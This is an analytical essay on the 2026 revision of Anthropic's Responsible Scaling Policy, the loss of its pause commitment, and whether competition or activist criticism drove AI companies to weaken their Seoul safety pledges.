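In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy matched dangerous abilities with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying it.

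A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to loosen its own rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how this exception expanded. In 2023 Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

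Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

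Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, all of which involve a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
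| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until it matches the rivals' safety |
| Rivals are close, and at least one can't make that argument | No delay |

Anthropic fears the third situation, which is probably the most likely. If a model could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, the policy also contains no promise to hold it back until the recommended safeguards are ready, unless the model is "highly capable" as well.

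Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, and the statement isn't a promise to pause. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which still included an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic offers more information in place of the old promise. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". If it goes ahead mainly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain why, and its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

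### Does the new policy fit the Seoul text?

Anthropic did what the Seoul preamble asks of a company that changes its approach. It published the new policy with a log of changes and gave its reasons at length.

Paragraph IV is a bigger problem. The preamble lets companies change how they meet the commitments, and paragraph IV is one of the commitments. In it, companies promise to stop if they can't keep the risk below their thresholds, with no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. Yet in version 3.0, Anthropic describes how, when the risk from the whole industry is high, it would justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add little to that risk.

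Anthropic could answer that companies set their own thresholds, so it may define intolerable risk relative to what competitors are doing. But such a limit would be weak, because it would rise whenever a competitor got careless.

A better defence is that Anthropic hasn't broken the promise to stop, because by its own account the situation it was worried about has not arisen. Its case is weaker on the other half of paragraph IV, which requires companies to set out a process for staying below their thresholds, because its policy now includes a process for going ahead when it is above them.

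In a milder form this conflict goes back to the October 2024 footnote, which Anthropic wrote five months after Seoul.

Anthropic has not renounced the Seoul commitments. Its transparency page, updated in July 2026, still lists them beside its description of the policy.

### Did activists have anything to do with it?

Anthropic's official reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators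 stepped in.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years.

This made it harder for Anthropic to admit that a model was dangerous. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic ever made an unreasonable call.

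Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping amateurs make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this uncertain position for a long time, and thinks a pause during it would look like a false alarm and help rivals raise money and recruit staff.

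Neither these people nor the critics blame activists. Gallagher blames competition and a system in which companies write their own rules and judge themselves by them. She cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept lost returns.

The dates also count against the activist explanation. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic was unlikely to be reacting to shaming at that point, since The Midas Project had just given it the best grade of any signatory. It did attract some criticism before the rewrite, but even a post from around May 2025 titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* said that the company had "mostly managed to avoid scandals".

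Few executives would admit to dropping a safety promise to avoid embarrassment, so their silence about activists proves little. But Karnofsky was unusually frank about how critics had affected him, and two of his remarks support the worry that shaming discourages new promises.

One is about people who treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable. He had always seen the 2023 policy as a first draft, and says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" one if he had looked at revisions that way. This is deterrence, or at least a description of how it would work, because a company that expects to be stuck with its first policy will promise less in it.

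The other is about outside review. Anthropic commits to a full independent review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Karnofsky explained that a reviewer who had seen confidential material could criticise the company unfairly, and the company would struggle to respond without revealing secrets. He also said that suitable reviewers were hard to find and that Anthropic was already trying out reviews voluntarily. But fear of public criticism was one reason Anthropic limited the promise.

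Neither remark is about a summit pledge or a protest, and Karnofsky still wants outside criticism. He says the old policy worked largely because falling short of it would have been embarrassing. It led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with weapons, which required cooperation from busy teams across the company. He expects the company to keep to its new roadmap to avoid embarrassment too, and he hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports so that those with weaker ones feel pressure to improve. He objects to people who criticise every change without asking whether it makes anyone safer.

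That is a fair request, but Anthropic is partly responsible for the reaction. Karnofsky accepts that the company let people believe it had bound itself to pause.

### What the retreat cost

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, particularly the loss of the pause promise, but changed their minds as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the footnote, which would tempt it to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. They preferred the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow.

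If they are right, a campaign that pushes a company into abandoning an empty promise has done some good. But even a promise that a company would probably break is of some use. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic's old promise made it harder to release a model without adequate safeguards, because critics and perhaps regulators would have attacked the company. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same outcry. They also report that some people now trust Anthropic's other commitments less, and fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return.

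The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were much harsher, finding in the July 2026 Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios reports that they called this "moving the goalposts". According to the reviewers, OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has backslid too. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel wants companies to treat the promise to pause as binding whatever their competitors do, and urges outsiders to keep reminding companies of that promise.

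The retreat barely affected Anthropic's results on the scorecard. The company kept its overall C+ from the previous edition and still had the best grade for its safety framework. A company deciding whether to copy Anthropic would have seen that Anthropic could drop its most famous promise, explain the decision well and stay in first place.

The pattern across the four companies also fits competition better than shaming. Google faced the most visible campaign, so if shaming had driven the retreat, Google should have led it. Google did make its protocols depend on what other developers did, but that wording was in its framework by February 2025, before PauseAI protested about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

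### New Delhi as a second test

The pledges that companies signed in New Delhi in February 2026 seem at first to fit the worry that shaming discourages new promises. Six months after the politicians' letter to Google, the companies promised usage statistics and tests in more languages, but nothing about danger thresholds. Anthropic lists the New Delhi commitments under economic research and access to its models, and the Seoul commitments under risk.

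The new promises are also easy to keep. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use its models since February 2025, so the first promise required little that the company wasn't already doing.

However, host governments strongly influence what companies sign at a summit, and governments had been losing interest in safety since before the campaigns. Their Paris declaration of February 2025 was already mostly about topics other than safety. At least seven Seoul signatories, including Google, signed in New Delhi, so shaming had not stopped Google from making pledges altogether. The usage promise also has a deadline, the next summit, which makes it easier to check than most of the Seoul text. Companies mainly afraid of being caught breaking a promise would have left out the deadline.

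### How much of the worry survives

Six Seoul signatories signed another voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, after more than a year of campaigns and bad scorecards. The accord covers outside evaluators, a subject on which critics had attacked Google. Its terms may prove weak, but companies are evidently still willing to sign safety promises.

xAI best fits the worry that shaming discourages new promises. After critics caught it failing to meet its honesty limit, it gave itself an excuse for such failures. But it added the excuse in a document written for Californian law, and the risk of fines explains its caution at least as well as the risk of criticism.

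There is little evidence that campaigns over the Seoul pledges have discouraged new promises, and much better evidence that competition has weakened old ones. Karnofsky's remarks do support a narrower worry, that companies will promise less if critics treat every revision as a betrayal. Campaigners can reduce that risk by saving their harshest criticism for companies that change their rules quietly or ignore them, which is roughly the distinction made in the Seoul preamble.

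Shaming may have deterred some promises without outsiders knowing, because only the companies can see which promises they decided not to make. The Geneva summit in June 2027 could be a better test than New Delhi if the Swiss government focuses it on extreme risks, as members of parliament have asked. Companies would then have to accept or refuse a new safety pledge knowing what happened to Google after the last one.
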